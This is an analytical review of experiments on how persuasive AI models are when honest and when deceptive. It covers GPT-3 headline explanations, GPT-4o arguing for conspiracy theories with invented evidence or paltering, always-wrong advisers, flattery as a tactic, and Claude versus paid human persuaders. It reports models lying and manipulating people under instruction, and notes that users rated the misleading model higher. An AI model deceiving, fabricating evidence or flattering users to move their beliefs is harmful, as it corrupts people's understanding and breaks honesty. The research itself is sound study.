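The same group had reached a more cautious conclusion in a smaller experiment. For *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (2022), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 128 people to rate 14 headlines before and after reading GPT-3's explanations. They converted the ratings to an accuracy score, which was higher when people were confident and right.

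| Headlines | Before | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged over the two kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by 23.7 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 24.2. This supports the title's claim that honest and deceptive explanations were equally convincing, although accuracy could again fall slightly further than it could rise.

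Within each kind of headline, the pattern is the reverse of that in the later experiment. On true headlines, honest explanations used about 66 percent of the available room and deceptive ones only 21 percent. On false headlines, honest explanations used 45 percent and deceptive ones 59 percent. Both experiments used GPT-3 and selected its explanations in a similar way. If deception were inherently more persuasive, its advantage should not switch from false headlines to true ones between experiments. The particular headlines and explanations probably matter more than deception itself.

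The 2022 experiment also tested whether an explanation's apparent author matters. GPT-3 wrote all the explanations, but some participants believed a human fact-checker had written them. Average accuracy was 56.1 percent with the human label and 57.6 percent with the AI label, and participants trusted the two sources about equally. The headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues did not answer this question.

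In a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answering alone got 75.3 percent of the questions right. With DeepSeek v3 arguing for the right answers, they got 83.6 percent, and with it arguing for wrong ones, 57.8 percent. Deception lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, and honest persuasion raised it by 8.3. But because people started with high accuracy, it had more room to fall than to rise. Honest persuasion achieved about a third of the possible 24.7-point gain, and deceptive persuasion less than a quarter of the possible 75.3-point loss.

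In all three experiments, a model that argued for the false side made people considerably less accurate. The evidence supports the claim that people are about as easy to mislead as to inform, but it does not establish that they are easier to mislead.

### Explanations that do not support their verdict

Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. An explanation is valid if its being true would guarantee that the verdict is true, and invalid otherwise. For example, one false headline reported that the Biden administration had begged Donald Trump for the nuclear command codes. GPT-3's deceptive explanation was that, according to the Trump campaign, Biden had been hiding from his record for decades. This explanation is invalid because, even if Biden had been hiding from his record, it would not follow that his administration had begged for the codes.

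Invalid explanations were less persuasive than valid ones on false headlines. The regression implies an average rating of 2.58 with valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones, a significant difference. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46).

The paper concludes that illogical deceptive explanations of false headlines do not affect people. But false headlines were still rated 2.35 after such explanations, well above the 1.6 or 1.7 they received after honest feedback and close to the 2.39 they received after a deceptive verdict with no explanation. If the figures are right, an illogical explanation added nothing to the effect of the verdict, but it did not make people reject the verdict either.

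The evidence for the effect of logic is also weaker than it appears. Each false headline had only one deceptive explanation, which was valid for four headlines and invalid for seven, so people who read valid explanations were judging different headlines from people who read invalid ones. The headlines with valid explanations included one that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, while those with invalid explanations included one that former vice president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People might believe the Musk headline more readily whatever the AI wrote.

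If people who saw only verdicts also gave lower ratings to the seven headlines with invalid explanations, the headlines themselves would be the likely cause. The paper describes the analysis as limited to people who read explanations, but the published table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for all participants. If the table is right, about half the ratings came from people who never saw an explanation, and the analysis mixes the two groups instead of comparing them. Including these people would make any effect of the explanations' logic look smaller than it was.

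Some of the labels are also debatable. One false headline said that Biden had no nuclear launch codes, and GPT-3 supported it by writing that he had no access to the procedures for ordering a strike. The researchers labeled this explanation invalid, although it nearly repeats the headline. They labeled another explanation valid, although it said that pro-Russian forces had been accused of beheading engineers, while the headline accused Vladimir Putin.

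A second analysis in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* supports the same conclusion. The researchers had GPT-4 divide each explanation into statements and estimate how likely people were to think that each was true and that it supported the verdict. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more when their statements seemed to support the verdict, but whether the statements seemed true made no significant difference. The researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, and it covers only 28 deceptive explanations, so the finding is tentative and needs testing in another experiment.

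An irrelevant explanation is probably harder to notice than one that contradicts itself, since nothing in it conflicts with the verdict. The paper recommends teaching people to recognize illogical arguments. That may help, but the experiment did not test it, and a liar with a better model could write valid arguments from false premises.

### Reflection, trust and knowledge

At the end, participants answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which invite a quick but wrong answer, so people who stop to think score higher. In other research, higher scorers have been better at recognizing fake news. Here, people's scores made no significant difference to how they responded to deceptive feedback. After a deceptive explanation, people who scored one standard deviation above average rated false headlines only about 0.05 points lower than average scorers did, and true headlines about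 the same. But three questions are a crude measure and could easily miss a modest benefit.

Trust in the AI mattered more. With deceptive feedback, people whose trust was one standard deviation above average rated false headlines 0.32 points higher when they saw only a verdict and 0.35 points higher when they also saw an explanation. These similar effects suggest that trust made people follow the verdict without making the reasons more persuasive. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have trusted the AI because it had already convinced them.

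Participants rated how much they knew about the topic of each headline. The paper suggests that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a public summary of the experiment from MIT Media Lab, describes them as "paradoxically, more influenced by the misleading reasoning."

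This claim is again based on an interaction estimate, which describes how one effect changes another. Adding the relevant coefficients gives the following ratings of false headlines.

| Self-rated knowledge | Deceptive verdict | Deceptive verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 2.26 | 2.60 |
| One standard deviation below average | 2.58 | 2.70 |

Adding the explanation raised belief by 0.34 points among people who rated their knowledge highly and by 0.12 points among those who did not, but the first group still believed the false headlines slightly less than the second. Knowledge seems to have helped people resist a verdict given without an explanation, and the explanation removed most of that advantage.

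One possible reason is that people who know little about a topic follow the verdict, so an explanation adds less, while those who know more need a reason before they change their minds. This fits the small effect of explanations on trivia, where people knew less about the false claims, but the researchers did not test the idea. They also relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, which may be wrong.

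### Detail and confidence in the wording

GPT-3's explanations were a sentence or two long and varied in style. Wu and colleagues controlled the wording to find out which features make an AI's answer persuasive. Their 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, read an AI's response, and judged them again. The scale ran from 0 to 100 with no midpoint, so participants had to take a side.

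The responses came in six versions, which combined low or high detail with low, medium or high confidence. Low-detail responses contained one fact and one source, while high-detail responses contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, such as "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" in response to a claim about the 2016 Olympics. High-confidence responses contained words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence responses contained neither hedges nor assurances.

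People moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium-confidence ones and 13.2 after high-confidence ones. They also moved further when the AI gave more detail. The paper gives the average movement as 11.6 points for both levels of detail, which must be a misprint. The overall average was about 13.1 points, so if 11.6 is the figure for low detail, the figure for high detail would be about 14.7.

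Detail also made people more likely to switch sides. Among hedged responses, it multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. For someone with a 20 percent chance of switching, that would raise it to about 37 percent. Compared with low confidence, medium confidence had a similar effect, but high confidence did not significantly increase switching.

Wu and colleagues conclude that overconfident wording can discourage people from changing sides. But they compared medium and high confidence only with low confidence, not with each other. The published figures for movement suggest that medium confidence was more persuasive than high confidence, though the difference is barely significant (p is about 0.04 by a rough calculation).

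The persuasive medium-confidence style is also the model's usual one. The researchers noticed that the model hedged only when they asked it to, so they used its ordinary wording for this version. A developer who wanted to make a chatbot more persuasive would not need to make it sound more certain.

On the factual claims, the AI was always right, and following it raised accuracy from 63.3 to 80.0 percent. The experiment therefore cannot show whether detail makes a wrong answer equally persuasive. It seems likely, since a model can easily invent sources and statistics. But among GPT-3's deceptive explanations of true headlines, longer ones were less persuasive, by about 0.03 points for each extra word, perhaps because the extra words gave people more to doubt. That result comes from 17 explanations that also differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about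 detail.

The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was always right, some of these people had probably ignored it or argued against it, and leaving them out may have made the AI look slightly more influential.

Participants also sometimes misunderstood the AI. After each response, they marked which side it had taken, and they were wrong about 10 percent of the time. When they misread its position, their belief moved away from its actual position in 75 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent when they understood it. Researchers who recorded only the final judgement would count many of these mistakes as distrust of the AI.

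## Conversations that argue for or against a conspiracy theory

The experiment with news headlines by Danry and colleagues did not settle whether deception persuades more than honesty, partly because people already leaned towards the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, published in January 2026 by Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues, instead had each participant name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at raising belief but remained about as good at lowering it.

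### Talking believers out of a theory

The method comes from an earlier project that used models only to debunk conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

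Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Their belief was about the same ten days later and two months later. Many psychologists had argued that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional needs and that evidence therefore cannot change those beliefs.

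A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's statements and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model did not significantly lower belief among the 1.2 percent of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. But the estimate for this small group is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

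In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. Meagan Phelan's summary for the journal's publisher, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes inconsistent screening of participants and a coding error that added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers' corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 believers in its main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding looks secure, although the point estimates above come from the uncorrected analysis.

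### Turning the model around

The 2024 paper left open whether a model would be equally persuasive when arguing for a falsehood. To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. They asked participants for a conspiracy theory they were "genuinely unsure" about. They then used another model to screen out firm believers and firm sceptics, and kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75. GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a conversation where the participant could send up to ten messages.

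The instructions told the model to be as persuasive as possible and to stay on its assigned side. In the first two experiments, they also allowed it to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The other two used the standard version, which argued for the theories just as readily given the same instructions.

One participant discussed the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, a much larger change than for most participants.

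| Experiment | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,092 people) | +13.7 points (12.3 to 15.1) | −12.1 points (10.2 to 14.2) |
| Second (814 people) | +11.9 points (10.4 to 13.5) | −12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0) |

The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment. Combining the experiments gives an advantage of about 0.4 points for arguing in favour of the theory, with a rough 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 2.2. Any average advantage for either direction is small.

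Nobody had a neutral conversation, which is a weakness of the design. The changes are measured from people's own first ratings, so the separate estimates for the two directions assume that belief would not have changed otherwise. In the control groups of the 2024 experiments, belief fell by 1 to 3 percent. If belief in these theories would have fallen by one point anyway, the model's effects in the first experiment would be 14.7 points upwards and 11.1 downwards. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups does not depend on this assumption, because people were randomly assigned to a side.

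The two groups also differed in how often beliefs shifted by a large amount. Belief shifted by at least 40 points for 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory and 8 percent of those who heard the case for it, while small shifts were more common in the second group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The limits of the scale could explain some of this, as in the headline experiment. People who heard the case against their theory started at about 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise. A 40-point fall was possible for anyone who started at 40 or above, but a 40-point rise was possible only for those who started at 60 or below.

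Results also varied by topic. For theories about COVID-19, the model raised belief by 20.5 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued against. For theories about election manipulation, which only 56 people chose, it raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory, and the 5.6-point fall when it argued against could be due to chance. Hearing the case for one theory also slightly raised belief in others that the conversation never mentioned.

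### Why people preferred the model that misled them

After the conversation, but before they learned about any deception, participants rated the model. The figures are from the first experiment.

| | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Quality of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
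| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

All four differences are significant and appeared again in the second experiment. The difference in trust is the weakest, at 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, and it was only just significant in the second experiment (p = 0.046). People considered the two models about equally unbiased, so they did not notice that one of them was allowed to make things up to support a theory that was probably false.

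Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the case for a conspiracy theory seems more informative because it violates expectations. That fits their results, since the gap was widest in the ratings of new information. Most people have already heard the official account of the Kennedy assassination, while a model that can invent documents can always offer something new. But invention cannot be the whole explanation, because people still found the model arguing for the theory slightly more informative in the third experiment, when it had to be accurate.

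They also suggest that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model arguing against a theory challenged their judgement while the other model affirmed it. This is less convincing for people who started near the middle of the scale, since either side contradicted about half of what they thought. It may still hold if people choose to write about theories they would like to be true. Comparing participants who started below 50 with those who started above it would test this, because the preference should shrink or reverse in the lower group.

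Whatever the reason, the ratings are a problem for developers who train models on users' approval, because users here would have rated the model that misled them higher.

### Correcting the belief afterwards

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read that the model might have misled them, and answered questions to confirm they had understood. A second AI, which could see the whole earlier conversation, went through the false statements and corrected them. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. (These figures do not quite add up with the earlier increases, probably because they come from different statistical models.)

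The researchers conclude that the correction more than undid the damage, which is true relative to people's starting level of belief. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 points below in the second. Compared with them, people who were first misled and then corrected still believed their theories about 6 points more in the first experiment and 10 points more in the second. People may have kept believing part of the false case after the correction, or the second AI may have argued less forcefully, since it was instructed to correct particular statements and not to attack the theory as a whole.

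The conditions were also close to ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, the experimenters admitted the deception, and the correcting AI had the full text of what the first one had written. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they could see what the researchers now wanted. Someone whom a chatbot misleads at home may never find out, and will rarely have a second adviser who can read the conversation.

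The researchers had to correct every participant they misled, so they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The effects of debunking lasted at least two months in the 2024 experiments, but nobody knows whether the effects of arguing for a conspiracy theory would last that long.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the standard GPT-4o had the same task but was told to always use accurate and truthful arguments, even when arguing for something that did not happen. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.2 points (9.0 to 13.5), about as much as before. Arguing for them raised belief by only 4.8 points (2.8 to 6.9), compared with 11.9 in the second experiment.

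To check whether the model obeyed, the researchers had a search-connected model from Perplexity rate each of its factual statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

| Experiment | Average accuracy, arguing for | Average accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 79 |
| Second | 77 | 89 |
| Third, with the accuracy rule | 90 | 91 |

In about 15 percent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was instructed to argue for a theory, the rule kept it from really doing so. Often it began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85 percent, the model argued as instructed, but the rule made it less persuasive.

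The paper puts this second loss at 67 percent compared with the second experiment, which seems to be a mistake. If *x* is the average rise in belief when the model argued as instructed, the overall average gives

0.854*x* + 0.146 × (−14.4) = 4.8

so *x* is about 8.1 points. That is 68 percent of the 11.9 points in the second experiment, so 67 percent is probably the share of the effect that remained. The model's persuasive power when it obeyed both instructions fell by about a third, and roughly half of the total improvement came from conversations in which it changed sides.

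An increase of 8 points from accurate arguments is still substantial. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute it to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two facts side by side to imply a connection. For example, someone arguing that several people plotted to kill President Kennedy could write that a congressional committee found this probable in 1979. A fact-checker examining only that statement would have to rate it true, even if the writer left out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording that a panel of scientists later rejected.

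This happened even without the rule. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements, hearing the case for a theory raised belief by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. This comparison is not randomized, and the theories that a model can defend accurately may be the ones with some truth in them. In those cases, a small rise in belief might be reasonable. But the result does mean that a high accuracy score for each statement doesn't guarantee that the whole argument is fair.

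The instruction is easy to add and did not detectably weaken debunking. It can help a developer who wants an honest chatbot, but a propagandist who writes the chatbot's instructions will leave it out. The researchers present it as a proof of concept, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so other models may follow it more or less strictly.

### Facts or persuasive skill

Debunking could work because the model supplies good evidence, because people defer to an AI, or because the model is patient and friendly. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 believers. In some groups, participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or thought they were debating it. In others, the model had to inform instead of persuade, or wrote answers half as long. One group read a single message written for them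 instead of having a conversation. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect.

The only change that did was telling the model to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it could still tell people that their theory was false. In the headline experiment, by contrast, a verdict without an explanation produced most of the effect. People who have just written down their reasons for believing something probably need those reasons answered, whereas someone judging an unfamiliar headline has little reason to doubt a verdict.

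The AI's arguments do not seem to persuade people only because they defer to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found that the arguments also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought the AI was a person.

These experiments give good reason to think that evidence matters more than charm, but they cannot show that the evidence has to be true, because the model was debunking and nearly all its evidence was true. The instruction to avoid evidence also ruled out reasoning of any kind, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of arguments. The conversations in which GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories help answer whether the evidence has to be true. When GPT-4o was allowed to make things up, it was as persuasive for the theories as against them,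 although its statements for them were less accurate. People therefore seem to be persuaded by specific material that looks like evidence and addresses their own reasons, and they are poor at telling whether it is real.

Arguments against a conspiracy theory had an advantage over arguments for it only when the model had to be accurate. Under the accuracy rule, the case against a theory moved people by about 11 points and the case for it by about 8, even when the model argued as instructed. The most likely reason is that there is usually more true evidence against a conspiracy theory than for it. If so, the rule helps the side with better evidence by limiting what the other side can use, even if readers can't recognize a lie.

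Selecting and arranging the evidence is also a persuasive skill that seems to matter a good deal. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking within days of two events, the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Few facts were available, especially about the man who shot at Trump, but conversations with a model still lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with a control group. These drops are smaller than the 12 to 17 points for older theories, as one would expect if evidence matters, though the participants and models also differed.

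Another group in each experiment read a list of the known facts. Comparing the published effects suggests that the list lowered belief by only about one point. The model had little more information than the list contained, but it could apply that information to the person's own theory. In the conversations about Trump, it relied less on evidence than it had with older theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. The single message in *Just the Facts* worked without a conversation, so the advantage over a list probably comes from answering a person's particular reasons rather than from conversing. A model arguing for a falsehood can also tailor its argument to those reasons.

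## Advisers that are always wrong

In the conspiracy experiments, each person talked to the model only once. People who use the same chatbot every day have a chance to learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones, Julia Wong and colleagues, tests whether they do. In four preregistered experiments, people discussed five questions with a model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People became wary of the model that was always wrong only if they saw the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, they followed its advice about as often as people followed the model that had always been right.

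### Thirty questions and five conversations

Each of the 30 questions had two possible answers. Fifteen questions were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. In a trial run, people got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing, because many questions had a tempting wrong answer. Only 19 percent knew that the water level in a swimming pool falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water. In the canoe, the rock displaces its own weight of water, but on the bottom it displaces only its own volume, which is less because rock is denser than water.

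Participants first answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. In the first three experiments, the first four conversations were about two right and two wrong answers that the participant had been especially sure of. An always-right model supported the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while an always-wrong model did the reverse. Both models agreed with the participant twice, so participants could not judge a model's accuracy by how often it agreed with them.

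The model was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was told to argue for the assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but in the first experiment they averaged just over one minute and six messages.

### What the last conversation measures

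In the fifth conversation, the model always disputed the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. People who are barely sure of an answer may switch by chance, so the researchers compared the results with a baseline switching rate of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence from 0 to 1. At this rate, someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who is 95 percent confident would switch 2.5 percent of the time.

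They also measured how far each person's confidence moved, on a scale from −100 to 100. Someone who starts 95 percent sure of their own answer and ends 60 percent sure of the model's answer has moved (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5 points.

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant was very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21 to 23 percent. The model's answer was right for about half the participants. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, averaging 95 percent. The model's output therefore supported a wrong answer for every participant, whatever the model's record.

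This changes the meaning of the paper's best-known figures. The abstract reports that people trusted the helpful model 67 percent of the time after feedback, but in those cases a model with a perfect record had persuaded them to give up a correct answer.

### Trust with and without feedback

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer in the last conversation. The three columns on the right describe the model's record in the first four.

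| Last question | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and right (third experiment) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the third experiment, the 46-point gap with feedback is highly significant. Without feedback, people followed the always-wrong model 10 points more often than the always-right one, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Those two groups had only 97 people in total, and a rough 95 percent interval runs from following the always-wrong model 10 points less often to following it 30 points more often. The result is therefore consistent with a little learning, though nothing close to 46 points, and does not show that people preferred the worse adviser.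 The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback made the difference, because it assigned feedback at random, while the first two experiments took place at different times.

Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. In the first experiment, people saw the model make four mistakes in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. On the fifth question, 61 percent still followed it, compared with a chance baseline of about 40 percent.

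In the third experiment, about ten people in a group of about 50 (21 percent) gave up an answer they had been nearly certain of. At the baseline rate, one or two would have, so the model probably misled some of them, although the paper describes the result as not significantly above chance (p = 0.067).

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in a model and lose it rather than gain it. But trust had little room to rise in the first two experiments, where about 89 percent of people followed the model even without feedback. It had more room in the third, where people without feedback switched about 44 percent of the time. Feedback raised this to 67 percent for the always-right model and lowered it to 21 percent for the always-wrong one, a change of about 23 points in each direction. By a rough test, the rise is significant too. Feedback therefore protected people from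 a bad adviser but also made them easier to mislead when a good adviser was wrong.

### Noticing mistakes without distrusting the model

People without feedback noticed some of the false arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the model disputed their answer, they switched 81 percent of the time if the model was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But resisting an always-wrong model earlier did not make them less likely to follow it on the last question. The paper suggests that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

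People's ratings afterwards reflected the adviser's accuracy slightly better than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, when asked how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave a rating of 4.0 out of 7 if it had always been wrong and 3.0 if it had always been right.

Feedback showed people that the model was wrong but not why, so they could not tell whether it was incompetent or dishonest. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the always-wrong model rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9.

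### Hints instead of conversations

Half of the participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct, without an explanation. These hints changed 17 percent of people's answers to the last question, while conversations changed 42 percent.

This gap is much larger than the 5 to 10 point rise in acceptance in the experiments that added a written explanation to a wrong verdict. Participants here were almost certain of their answer, and a contradiction without an explanation gives a confident person little reason to change it. The model could also reply to objections, unlike a fixed paragraph. The experiment had no group that read only a written explanation, so it cannot separate the effect of the model's reasons from the effect of discussing them.

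The adviser's record also affected how often people followed hints. With feedback, people followed hints 25 percent of the time if the earlier ones had been right and 6 percent if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. People may therefore have learned a simple rule about whether the model's answers were good, without building up a relationship with it. The record's effect on the number of switches was not significantly larger in conversations than with hints. Its effect on confidence was, though only just (p = 0.049).

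### People as advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had been right either every time or half the time. The 386 participants came from Prolific, and everyone who received advice also received feedback.

Across all conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's answer 65 percent of the time, but these figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for what the person already believed. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, people switched about 71 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 48 percent with human advisers. Both advisers look somewhat less persuasive on that question, though the gap between them is slightly larger.

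A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of participants after a perfect record and 55 percent after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51 percent after a perfect record and 45 percent after a mixed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were not experts, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they had to argue for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Their poor reasons may have kept them from getting credit for right answers. The experiment shows that GPT-5 is more persuasive than a random stranger on questions like these, but a physics teacher might have done much better than the stranger.

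### Flattery and the willingness to think

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the model complimented the participant in its first message, the odds of success were about 2.5 times higher, the difference between a 50 percent chance and a 71 percent chance.

Flattery may not be what persuades people, because a model may flatter those who already seem ready to agree. The researchers adjusted for the participant's opening message, but they did not assign flattery at random. Flattery is also not essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 persuaded most participants while flattering them in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

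Participants in the first three experiments also completed a questionnaire about their susceptibility to persuasion. The clearest result was for need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about four points less likely to switch, which is a small effect. Participants' ratings of their own expertise in physics, logic and probability did not predict resistance.

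### When the truth has an advantage

If false arguments were reliably weaker, discussing a claim with a model would usually bring people nearer the truth. Jones and colleagues tested whether they are weaker by combining 677 conversations from all four experiments. In each conversation, the model disagreed with the participant, and its record did not determine which side it took. The model won 81 percent of these conversations when it argued for the right answer and 71 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

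Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident at the start. The next table gives the success rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

| Participant's initial confidence | Model argues for the right answer | Model argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

People who were confident and right resisted much more than people who were confident and wrong. This is likely because the first group knew something about the subject and could use it to find a flaw in the model's argument. People who were unsure followed true and false arguments about equally. A later version of the paper on arguing for and against conspiracy theories, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), extends this to several newer models and reports no consistent advantage for the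 truth.

True hints were no more persuasive than false ones. In the early part of the third experiment, people without feedback followed 25 percent of the true hints that contradicted them and 32 percent of the false ones. False answers seem to be less persuasive than true ones only when the model has to argue for them.

Sometimes the model could not defend the wrong answer at all. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but GPT-4.5 sometimes had to argue for day 5, and it gave up in 54 percent of those conversations. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most trouble. In the fourth experiment, arguing for the truth gave human advisers a 32-point advantage (65 percent compared with 33) and GPT-5 a 15-point advantage (78 compared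 with 63, p = 0.06). The difference between the two advantages is not significant. Still, if the truth has an advantage partly because advisers argue badly for falsehoods, that advantage may shrink as models improve.

Another reason for caution is that accidental errors could be more convincing than these deliberate ones. The model could usually have given the right answer when it argued for the wrong one, and models may be more persuasive when they argue for the answer they would have given anyway.

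### A quiz with paid persuaders

The quiz in which DeepSeek v3 argued for right and wrong answers was a follow-up to a larger experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Jiacheng Liu, Francesco Salvi and colleagues, describes both. In the Claude experiment, 888 Americans each answered ten two-choice questions. 180 of them worked alone, and the others discussed each question with either Claude or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee.

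Some questions were ordinary trivia, and others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong" for the first person on the moon. The rest asked for forecasts about the next two weeks, and for these the persuader saw the recent trend instead of an answer.

| | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
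| Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy after arguments for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy after arguments for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

(For forecasts, the researchers counted the continuation of the trend as the right answer when they measured following, but used the real outcome to measure accuracy, so the two halves of the table do not match exactly.)

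Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders both when it was truthful and when it was deceiving people, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving them. Liu and colleagues link part of its success to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which statistically account for about 1.5 of the 7.6 points in its overall lead. They did not vary the wording, but Wu and colleagues did and found that very confident wording was no more persuasive than plain wording.

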